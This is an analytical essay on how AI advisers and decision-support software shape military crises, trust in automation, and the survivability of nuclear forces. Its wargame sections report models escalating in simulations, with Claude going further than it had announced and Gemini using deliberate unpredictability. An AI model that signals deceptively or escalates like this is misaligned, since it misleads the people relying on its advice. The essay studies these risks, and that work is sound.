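Adl and Williams compared three Chinese models with five Western ones, which took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The Chinese models were somewhat more escalatory on average, but the groups overlapped. When the instructions raised the possibility of coercion, Grok 4.2, an American model, was slightly more escalatory than China's DeepSeek V3.2. The spread among the Western models was about twice the difference between the two groups' averages.

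There are strong reasons to be cautious about these results. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 games as the output of a mock program standing in for a real model, including 317 of the 2,572 English-language games behind their main findings. They could not confirm that a real model produced any of the Chinese or Danish games. The study therefore does not show how a Chinese model would answer a Chinese officer in Chinese. The simulated dispute is also between allies, who have more reason to hold back than rivals do.

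In the first round of Solopova and colleagues' exercises, Alibaba's Qwen agreed with the students less than most other models did, but the American Grok agreed with them even less. A model's role may matter too. Elbaum and Panter describe a 2025 study by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. This evidence suggests that a government would learn more from knowing which model a rival uses, and what instructions the model has, than from knowing which country made it.

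### When rivals' advisers are related

Rivals might understand each other better if their AI advisers use the same open-weight model or were trained from the same teacher model. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration", but Claude was often doing it deliberately. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was assuming that its rival reasoned the way it did, which would have been much closer to the truth against another GPT-5.2.

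A staff with a copy of its rival's model could also prompt it for a recommendation from the rival's position. This would work best at a low temperature, when the model gives similar answers each time. But the staff would have to guess the rival's data and instructions, which can greatly affect the answer. By turn 5 of the game between copies of Claude, one copy was almost four points behind. On turn 7 it threatened a strategic attack while the other copy made a much weaker nuclear threat, and it won the game because of that difference. Payne does not report whether models generally predicted their own copies better than other models.

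As with false alarms, though, related advisers may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that each side's adviser wrongly recommends escalation in 10 percent of ambiguous incidents. Suppose also that serious fighting follows 20 percent of the time when only one side errs, since the other may stay calm and ask what is happening, and 80 percent of the time when both err.

| Relation between the errors | Only one side errs | Both sides err | Serious fighting |
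|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 1% | 4.4% |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 9% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Always shared | 0% | 10% | 8.0% |

In this invented example, completely shared errors nearly double the risk of fighting. Under different assumptions they can reduce it, because fewer incidents involve an error by either side. If one side's error led to fighting half the time, the risk would fall from 9.8 percent with independent errors to 8 percent with shared ones. Each additional shared error replaces two errors by one side alone, so related advisers are more dangerous only if a shared error is more than twice as likely to cause fighting as an error by one side.

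If only one side uses a language model, the two sides will probably make less similar mistakes than if both use the same model, although a human staff and a model can share some assumptions. A second army that adopts its rival's model could therefore make fewer mistakes than before and still make the crisis more dangerous, if its remaining mistakes coincide with its rival's.

There is little evidence on how similar the advisers' mistakes would be. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the six models was 0.41, and it was 0.39 with the students included, a tiny difference. The exercises had no correct answers, so these scores don't measure whether the models make the same mistakes.

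Chupilkin's results are more worrying, because the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, even though the models came from 13 developers. In *The Prompt War*, success and domestic support also drove the ratings of most of the older models, which came from three American companies. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was an exception, because a high chance of victory made it less willing to invade. If both sides' intelligence reports overstated the chance of a quick victory, both AI advisers might therefore favour war, even if different developers had made them.

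### Playing a leader and advising one

Many of these experiments assigned the model a role. Payne's instructions described the leader of State Beta as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks. Gemini drew on that description in its reasoning when it called its own unpredictability a tool, so some of what Payne calls its "madman" strategy may be role-play. Role-play can't explain everything, because all three models played both leaders and kept their distinct styles. Elbaum and Panter describe a more ordinary use, in which an officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. That officer would not ask the model to act out a personality, and would probably want several options to compare.

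An adviser can also suggest options that an experiment's menu leaves out. Of Payne's 30 actions, 21 are forms of pressure or attack, eight are concessions by one side, one is a return to the starting positions, and none is a private trade. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, while the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. The models could not have proposed such a deal as an action, however well they understood the simulated crisis.

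These simulations also do not compare crises in which both sides have AI advice with crises in which only one side or neither has it. Models made the decisions for every side in Payne's games, and no people played under the same rules. People might have escalated less, or they too might have seen that concessions lost territory and refused to make any.

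## How commanders and staffs use the advice

Most of those simulations left the decisions to language models. An army that uses decision-support software leaves them to people, who may trust it too much or too little. American air defence has examples of both. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in friendly aircraft, and Horowitz blames the crews' false confidence in the system. The USS *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 was the reverse. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

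The Patriot crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Because of these tendencies, the same software can affect two militaries differently. Suppose each side gets a false warning that the other's fleet is about to attack. A staff that trusts the software sends its own ships to sea, while one that distrusts it waits for a reconnaissance flight.

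### Trust over time

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three stages. At first, people overestimate the technology, so they stop looking for its errors. In the second stage, which he calls the trust gap, its failures disappoint them, but engineers keep improving it until it works better than its users believe. In the third stage, calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

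His example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders, which probably made their army less effective. More recently, soldiers who call for air support told researchers that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, because a government might act on an unreliable warning, or overrate its surveillance and take chances in a crisis. During a trust gap, it might ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm in time. He adds that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. The three stages are a sketch rather than a measured pattern. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a period of hype, and an early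 accident can turn a military against a technology it had begun to use.

Horowitz describes one military at a time, but the course of a crisis depends on how staffs on both sides treat their software's advice. Suppose each side's software has a 10 percent chance of wrongly warning of an attack. An overtrusting staff mobilises after 80 percent of false warnings, a calibrated staff after 20 percent and a distrustful staff after 5 percent. If one side mobilises, its rival sees real forces moving. An overtrusting rival mobilises in response 80 percent of the time. A calibrated rival asks what is going on and mobilises 20 percent of the time. A distrustful rival notices late, has less time to ask, and mobilises 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that overtrusting staffs ignore 5 percent of correct warnings, calibrated staffs 10 percent and distrustful staffs 60 percent.

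| How the two staffs treat the software | Both mobilise because of a false warning | Correct warnings each side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Both overtrust it | 12.8% | 5% and 5% |
| One overtrusts it, the other distrusts it | 3.6% | 5% and 60% |
| One overtrusts it, the other is calibrated | 3.2% | 5% and 10% |
| One is calibrated, the other distrusts it | 0.9% | 10% and 60% |
| Both are calibrated | 0.8% | 10% and 10% |
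| Both distrust it | 0.4% | 60% and 60% |

The figure for two overtrusting staffs is 2 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80, because either side can start the sequence. With these invented numbers, two overtrusting staffs are by far the most likely to mobilise against each other by mistake. Two distrustful staffs are the least likely to do so, but they would also miss most real attacks.

If one side trusts the software too much and the other ignores correct warnings, the greater danger is a deliberate attack. The first side is too confident that it can find its enemy's forces, and the enemy would probably not react in time, so a surprise attack looks promising.

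A rival without the software notices late, much like a staff that distrusts it. Using the same numbers, if only one side has the software and overtrusts it, the chance that its false warning leads both to mobilise is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 3.2 percent, leaving aside mistakes the rival makes with its older methods. If the rival gets the same software and overtrusts it too, the risk rises to 12.8 percent. If the rival has the software but is calibrated, the risk stays at 3.2 percent.

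Two armies that rush similar tools into service at the same time are therefore a particular worry, since both could be overtrusting at once.

### Experiments on trust

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how trust varies with knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which could be wrong, and participants could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

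After receiving advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

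The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The beginners, whom the theory describes as averse to AI, also changed their answers more often than the experts did. There is better evidence that knowledge helps: among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. The study cannot show whether Chinese officers trust software more than American officers do, because the participants were ordinary adults and the analysis adjusts for differences between countries instead of comparing them.

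In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labeled as thoroughly tested, while the label made almost no difference to the public.

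Both groups seem to have rejected correct advice often, in 44 percent of these rounds for the cadets and 45 percent for the public. But these figures probably overstate their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet they count about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice. If they also included rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

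Training may not be the only reason the cadets did better. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Cadets are also not commanders, and identifying a picture is much simpler than judging what a rival intends.

The task could not measure what people miss when a machine fails to alert them, but an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, cited by Horowitz, did. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people follow wrong advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As both armies' software improves, it should make fewer mistakes, but staffs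 may catch a smaller share of them.

### Schneider's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run crisis games in which groups of people decide how to use AI. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, reports results from one of them. The 214 players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research, formed 48 teams that played advisers to the American president. A US carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams had to set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the AI was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained the weapon's crew was.

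Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. Unlike the cadets, these experts apparently did not adjust their trust to what they knew about the system. But with about 24 teams in each condition, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of teams choosing an action. The AI also controlled a weapon, although teams could limit it to targeting. In the second part of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams' choices then depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate.

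In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese leader in a later version of the game. His team could use an AI hub to coordinate a fleet's defences, and learned that it had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group required human approval before the system fired, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway. This is one player's account, but it suggests that people are reluctant to give up the final decision even when they hear that a system is reliable. They may still accept most of its advice. On a Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what having a human in the loop means if all that person's information comes from AI.

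People may also judge a rival's accidents more harshly when AI is involved. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) cites an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg on accidents that killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate when the rival's weapon used AI than when a human alone operated it. If governments react the same way, a rival that adopts AI would have to cause fewer accidents than before to keep the risk of retaliation the same.

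### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as an efficient way to make predictions, by which they mean filling in missing information. A decision also needs data to base the prediction on and judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. Software might estimate a 70 percent chance that a truck carries a missile launcher and a 5 percent chance that hitting it would kill civilians, but someone still has to decide whether destroying the launcher is worth that risk.

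As AI becomes less expensive, militaries use more of it, so the data and judgement it requires become more valuable. Automation works well when the data are good and the goals are clear, as in some logistics, but in war the data are often poor and the goals unclear. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect rivals to attack each other's data and judgement. They therefore predict uncertainty and organisational friction rather than the fast robotic wars that others expect. If they are right, parity in use depends largely on whether the two armies' judgement is equally good.

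Human judgement can become more important even as people have less time for it. Suppose a legal adviser has five hours a day to review ten proposed strikes, or 30 minutes for each. If software raises the number to 100, each gets three minutes. The army could hire nine more advisers, but if its rival doesn't do the same, its commanders may feel they cannot accept the delay.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment provides some evidence on how pressure affects people who use AI advice. In the harder half of the rounds, participants had less time or could see less of the aircraft, and they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and about 4 points more often after human advice. Haste may explain only part of this, because relying on an adviser is sensible when part of the aircraft is hidden.

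Chivvis and Kavanagh found the opposite tendency when they took experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the experts were offered an AI assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. This slowed them down, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would suggest. However, this was only a discussion, so delay carried no military risk. One expert compared using the assistant to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group with little time and too much confidence in the AI might simply adopt its view.

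### American, Chinese and Russian institutions

The US military is under strong pressure to adopt AI quickly, both from Hegseth's order to become an "AI-first" force and from individual commanders. Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. Rules have not always kept up with adoption. Futurism reported that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command and control. However, all West Point cadets now learn the basics of working with AI. Horowitz's first stage seems the most likely danger for the US military as a whole, though some younger officers may already have a better sense of how far to trust AI.

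China's leaders reportedly distrust their officers' judgement. For about a decade, Chinese military media have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Horowitz argues that autocrats may welcome AI because it lets them rely on fewer people and centralise control. He thinks China may be especially prone to this because Leninist governments tend not to set rival military organisations against each other.

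An officer who thinks the software is wrong is in a difficult position if the leadership trusts it more than its officers, because overruling it could look like disobedience. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who answers mainly for loyalty has less reason to check the software's advice. Chinese commanders also share authority with political commissars, who could offer a second opinion or be just as afraid to object. No public evidence shows how PLA staffs treat AI advice in practice, so these are guesses based on incentives.

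Even less is known about how Russian staffs use AI advice. *The Russian Way of War* (2016), by Lester Grau and Charles Bartles, describes small tactical staffs that rely on standard calculations and commanders who choose from a set of rehearsed battle drills. Software that ranks such options would fit this system easily. False reports from subordinates may be a greater weakness. In November 2024, Russian media reported the removal of a general, Gennady Anashkin, after pro-war bloggers complained that officers under him had falsely claimed to hold villages near Siversk. A program that treated such claims as accurate would give high-confidence advice based on the wrong front line.

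### RYAN

Soviet intelligence had a similar problem in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes a computer model used in the programme. The model weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic items and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 safe and a score below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

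KGB officers abroad also looked for signs of war, such as lights on late at night in defence ministries or unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, he and his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in. Moscow then took the reports as a reason to ask for more. A decision aid that counts such reports measures headquarters' fear as well as the enemy's activity, and better software would not fix that.

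Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The 1990 review concluded that they may have genuinely feared an attack during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. Simon Miles, who used records from the Soviet Union's allies, argued in 2020 that RYAN was still under construction in 1983 and that the war scare is largely a myth. It is also unclear how much the officers' reports affected the model's score, or whether the score influenced any decision. RYAN is therefore good evidence that biased reporting can feed a decision aid, but not that a computer nearly started a war.

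The 1990 review also gives an example of one side not reacting. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet military activity but did not recommend raising the alert level of American forces. If the Soviet alarm was real, his decision avoided a response that could have seemed to confirm it. He did not know how afraid Soviet leaders might be. An American warning system with the same biases as RYAN might have advised him to respond in kind.

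### Petrov

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct more than formal protocol. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he also knew the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov later gave further reasons, including that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles.

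If Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he knew the system was immature, his case is less reassuring about future officers. He was right to distrust a system with a short record, but an officer whose AI had given correct warnings for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it. Horowitz fears that automation bias could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to leave the judgement to the machine.

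Analysts also disagree about how close the world came to disaster. Horowitz writes that if Petrov had trusted the machine, "nuclear war could have easily resulted". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts this, because Soviet commanders would have waited for confirmation from other sources before launching. Russia's mission to the United Nations said much the same in 2006, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Much of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

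American false alarms lend Podvig some support. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Each time, officers checked the warning against radar and satellite data and found no sign of missiles. Independent sources protected both countries, regardless of the character of the person on watch. Decision-support software could weaken that protection by combining satellite data, radar data and reports into one picture, so that an officer no longer sees when the radar data contradict a warning. If both militaries adopt such software, each can preserve the check by showing its officers raw readings from at least one sensor that bypass the software.

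## Nuclear forces when both sides can find and track more

Even if every government keeps people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, software built for conventional war can change the conditions under which they decide. It may help a military find an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, which would threaten the enemy's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It may bring conventional defeat so quickly that the losing government considers using nuclear weapons. It may also recommend strikes on radars and headquarters that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

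Counterforce means attacking an enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces. Software that recognises trucks carrying conventional missiles can also find trucks carrying nuclear ones, so an army doesn't need a special tool for counterforce. Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either kind of missile.

### Following one launcher

Russia, China and North Korea keep many of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Sensors are much better now, but an attacker still has to detect each truck, identify it, track it, pass on its location and strike before it moves.

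Detection depends mostly on satellites. Ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get in only about 30 percent of hours over land, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked a year of hourly weather at four American bomber and submarine bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once in only 64 hours. Radar works at night and through cloud but costs much more. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Those satellites could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers about a hundredth as much ground. AI can suggest where to point satellites, but the number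 of satellites still limits how much they can cover.

China is also building up its sensors. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), it has a radar satellite that stays above the same part of the Earth and has a resolution of about 20 metres. A large missile truck is roughly that long, so the satellite would be much better at finding ships than at recognising launchers.

AI helps most with identification, because there are too many pictures for people to look through. But launchers are rare, so even accurate software can report more false launchers than real ones. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 200,000 ordinary trucks, and the software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes only one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. It will report 19 real launchers and about 200 false ones. The defender can make this worse by disguising its launchers. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers worked on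 a missile launcher that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry. The software may also mislead its users by overstating its accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force target-recognition program that did well until its testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles in view. It was then right 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate.

Tracking a mobile launcher means following the same truck from one image to the next. Software can match the sightings, but only if satellites or drones supply them often enough. One kind of radar detects only moving vehicles, so it loses a launcher that parks. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated the whole task and found that tracking launchers by radar from space would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could defeat such a system with cheap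 countermeasures, some of which it already has. Launch and satellite costs have fallen since, which weakens the cost estimate more than the point about countermeasures.

Passing on a truck's location can take seconds if the communications work. Someone must then approve an attack that could start a nuclear war, and the weapon has to reach the truck, which AI does little to speed up. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after 30 minutes, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, and an attacker might be able to redirect a missile in flight, but only if it can still see the truck.

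The success rates of these steps multiply, so if each of the five works 98 percent of the time, the whole sequence works about 90 percent of the time. Perfect identification would raise that only to 92 percent, because the other four steps could still fail.

### Twenty launchers

A 90 percent success rate would be excellent in an ordinary battle, but it would probably not be enough to destroy all of a force of 20 nuclear launchers. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, and two launchers survive on average. With a 99 percent success rate, that chance rises to 82 percent. To be 90 percent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent against each.

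Real attacks would not be independent. If the defender finds a disguise that fools the software, it can put that disguise on every truck. Fetter and Sankaran explain that images designed to fool one model often fool models built by other teams, so the attacker cannot count on a different program to catch the disguised trucks. The following table shows what happens when shared failures are possible but the average success rate stays at 90 percent.

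| Success against each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number surviving | Chance that ten or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 12% | 2 | Almost zero |
| 99%, independent | 82% | 0.2 | Almost zero |
| 97% if the software works as expected, 27% if a disguise fools it (a one in ten chance) | 49% | 2 | About 10% |
| All destroyed, or none (a one in ten chance) | 90% | 2 | 10% |

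Shared failures therefore make complete success more likely, but also make a disastrous failure possible. An attacker could not tell from a 90 percent success rate alone whether its system's failures would be shared or independent. Peacetime tests may not help, because the defender has good reason to save its best disguises for a war. Fetter and Sankaran add that an army can learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war but would have no time to do so just before a nuclear one.

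Attacker and defender may also draw opposite conclusions from the same number. At 99 percent, the attacker still has an 18 percent chance of leaving at least one launcher, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Optimists therefore argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. But the owner of the 20 launchers faces an 82 percent chance of losing them all, so even if its arsenal deters a calm rival, it has a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. An attacker that expects this has more reason to attack, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear.

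### Whether nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy

For decades, nuclear deterrence rested on the fact that a first strike could not destroy a country's whole arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that technology is weakening this basis for deterrence. States have protected their weapons by hardening them in concrete silos, hiding them and having many of them. Better accuracy makes hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding less effective, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

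Their strongest evidence concerns silos. In a summary for the Belfer Center, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. If failures are independent, firing one warhead at each silo would leave about 20 silos intact, and firing two at each would leave about two. With three at each, or 600 warheads, the chance of destroying every silo would be 82 percent. The improvement came from better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position, and AI had little to do with it. The owner of the silos could still launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

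Horowitz doubts that the argument extends to mobile forces. An attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at the same time, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Each step can go wrong, especially if the defender is expecting an attack, and Horowitz thinks this risk would make most attackers hesitate. He concedes that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts expect.

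Submarines are even harder to find. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine makes surface waves only 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Navies could instead place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out faint sounds. British and Chinese submarines are more exposed to this because they have to pass through known chokepoints. Following a submarine after it has passed the sensors would be difficult, because small underwater drones have little power and limited means of communication.

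Most recent work supports Horowitz. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's forces are "poor and declining". But Lieber and Press are hard to dismiss altogether. They write that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Outsiders knew little about this at the time, so public calculations today may also leave out secret capabilities.

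The two views also differ less than they seem to. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep forces that can survive an attack and weaker ones to struggle to do so. SIPRI similarly expects large, varied arsenals to stay fairly secure, but says small ones may become more vulnerable. They disagree mainly about how large an arsenal must be to be safe, which matters most for China.

The danger may be greatest before the trucks leave their bases. Software can watch a few dozen known garrisons much more easily than it can search a country's roads, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that detecting preparations to disperse could tempt a rival to attack before the launchers leave. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), North Korea's launchers are "highly survivable once dispersed", so its leaders have a reason to disperse them early.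 If two rivals watch each other's garrisons closely, each has to move its missiles sooner in a crisis, and each will see the other doing so.

### Fast defeat and shared command systems

The danger from these pressures depends partly on how a country plans to use its weapons. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes if they detect an incoming attack, a policy called launch on warning. This keeps a first strike from destroying those missiles in their silos, but leaves little time to discover a false alarm. SIPRI reports that France does not have this policy, and that China and India, which have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A false alarm is less dangerous for a state that needs hours to get its weapons ready, but that state is also more vulnerable to a surprise attack.

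Better tracking could push such a state towards launch on warning. If Chinese leaders thought American software could find their launchers, they would have a reason to put warheads on missiles in peacetime and prepare to fire them early. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing a launch-on-warning capability, which China calls "early warning counterstrike". AI is at most one reason for that change, which may already have made SIPRI's description of the Chinese posture partly out of date.

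Horowitz's fear of rapid conventional defeat supports the same conclusion, because a government that lost its air defences and airfields within a day might expect its nuclear forces to be attacked next. Such a one-sided defeat is less likely if both sides have equally capable software, unless targeting is so fast that whoever strikes first wins.

When conventional and nuclear forces share systems, a conventional attack can also damage nuclear forces by mistake. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles and can alert missile defences in either kind of war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. If American planning software ranked Chinese targets by how much their loss would disrupt attacks on ships, a headquarters that directs many DF-26 launchers would rank high. If that headquarters also controlled nuclear missiles, Beijing could see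 a strike on it as the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces. Johnson argues that, for this reason, AI-enhanced conventional weapons will increase the risk of inadvertent escalation.

Planners can tell the software to avoid such sites, but only if they know which sites serve both purposes. If only one side has AI, only that side can make this mistake at machine speed. When both have it, a Chinese system might recommend blinding an American warning satellite because the satellite supports missile defences, on the same day that an American system recommends hitting the headquarters. If both strikes went ahead, each would seem to confirm the other side's worst interpretation. Fetter and Sankaran point out that replacing a few large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones would make nuclear command much harder to disrupt, which could reduce this danger.

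Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radars, according to SIPRI. The broader nuclear policy that Russia approved in 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. Strikes on nuclear-related targets therefore need not cause nuclear escalation, though Russia would have seen the same strikes very differently if they had come from the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

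### Equal software and unequal arsenals

Better tracking does not cancel out when both sides have it, as some military advantages do, because a country's ability to find its rival's launchers does nothing to hide its own. Suppose country A has 200 launchers and country B has 20. An attack that relies on older tracking destroys half the launchers it targets, and AI raises this to 95 percent.

| Who has AI tracking | A's launchers surviving an attack | B's launchers surviving an attack | Chance that B loses all 20 |
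|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 | 10 | Almost zero |
| A only | 100 | 1 | 36% |
| B only | 10 | 10 | Almost zero |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 36% |

B is just as vulnerable when both have AI as when only A has it. Catching up may make a crisis worse, because B can now reduce A's retaliation by striking first and still risks as much by waiting. The table also favors B by assuming it has enough accurate weapons to hit A's 200 launchers. If B instead kept its old tracking and doubled its force to 40 launchers, its chance of losing them all to A's attack would fall from 36 to 13 percent.

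The real arsenals are unequal too. The SIPRI Yearbook estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 stockpiled warheads and Russia about 4,300, with roughly 1,700 to 1,800 deployed on each side. China had at least 600, most of them in storage, which was already a large increase. In 2023, *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, by Lieber and Press, put China's deliverable warheads at about 350 and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of each force, about 86 deployed Russian warheads would remain but only about 30 Chinese ones, even if China had loaded all its warheads onto missiles in time. Missile defences would also have a better chance of stopping 30 warheads than 86.

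Horowitz proposes that a state's confidence in its second strike affects how it uses AI. A confident state has little need to automate early warning, delegate authority or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, steps that may add speed or endurance but reduce control. A state that fears losing its weapons might accept those risks. He expects North Korea and Pakistan to be more tempted to take such steps than the United States, whose officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks.

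The hypothesis fits the United States and Russia only with an added explanation. Russia has the larger stockpile and should be confident, yet it has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons early in a war. That is plausible, but a second explanation makes the theory harder to prove wrong. Horowitz's reasoning counts in favour of parity, because it suggests Russia might take fewer nuclear risks if it matched American AI in conventional war, and more if only American AI improved.

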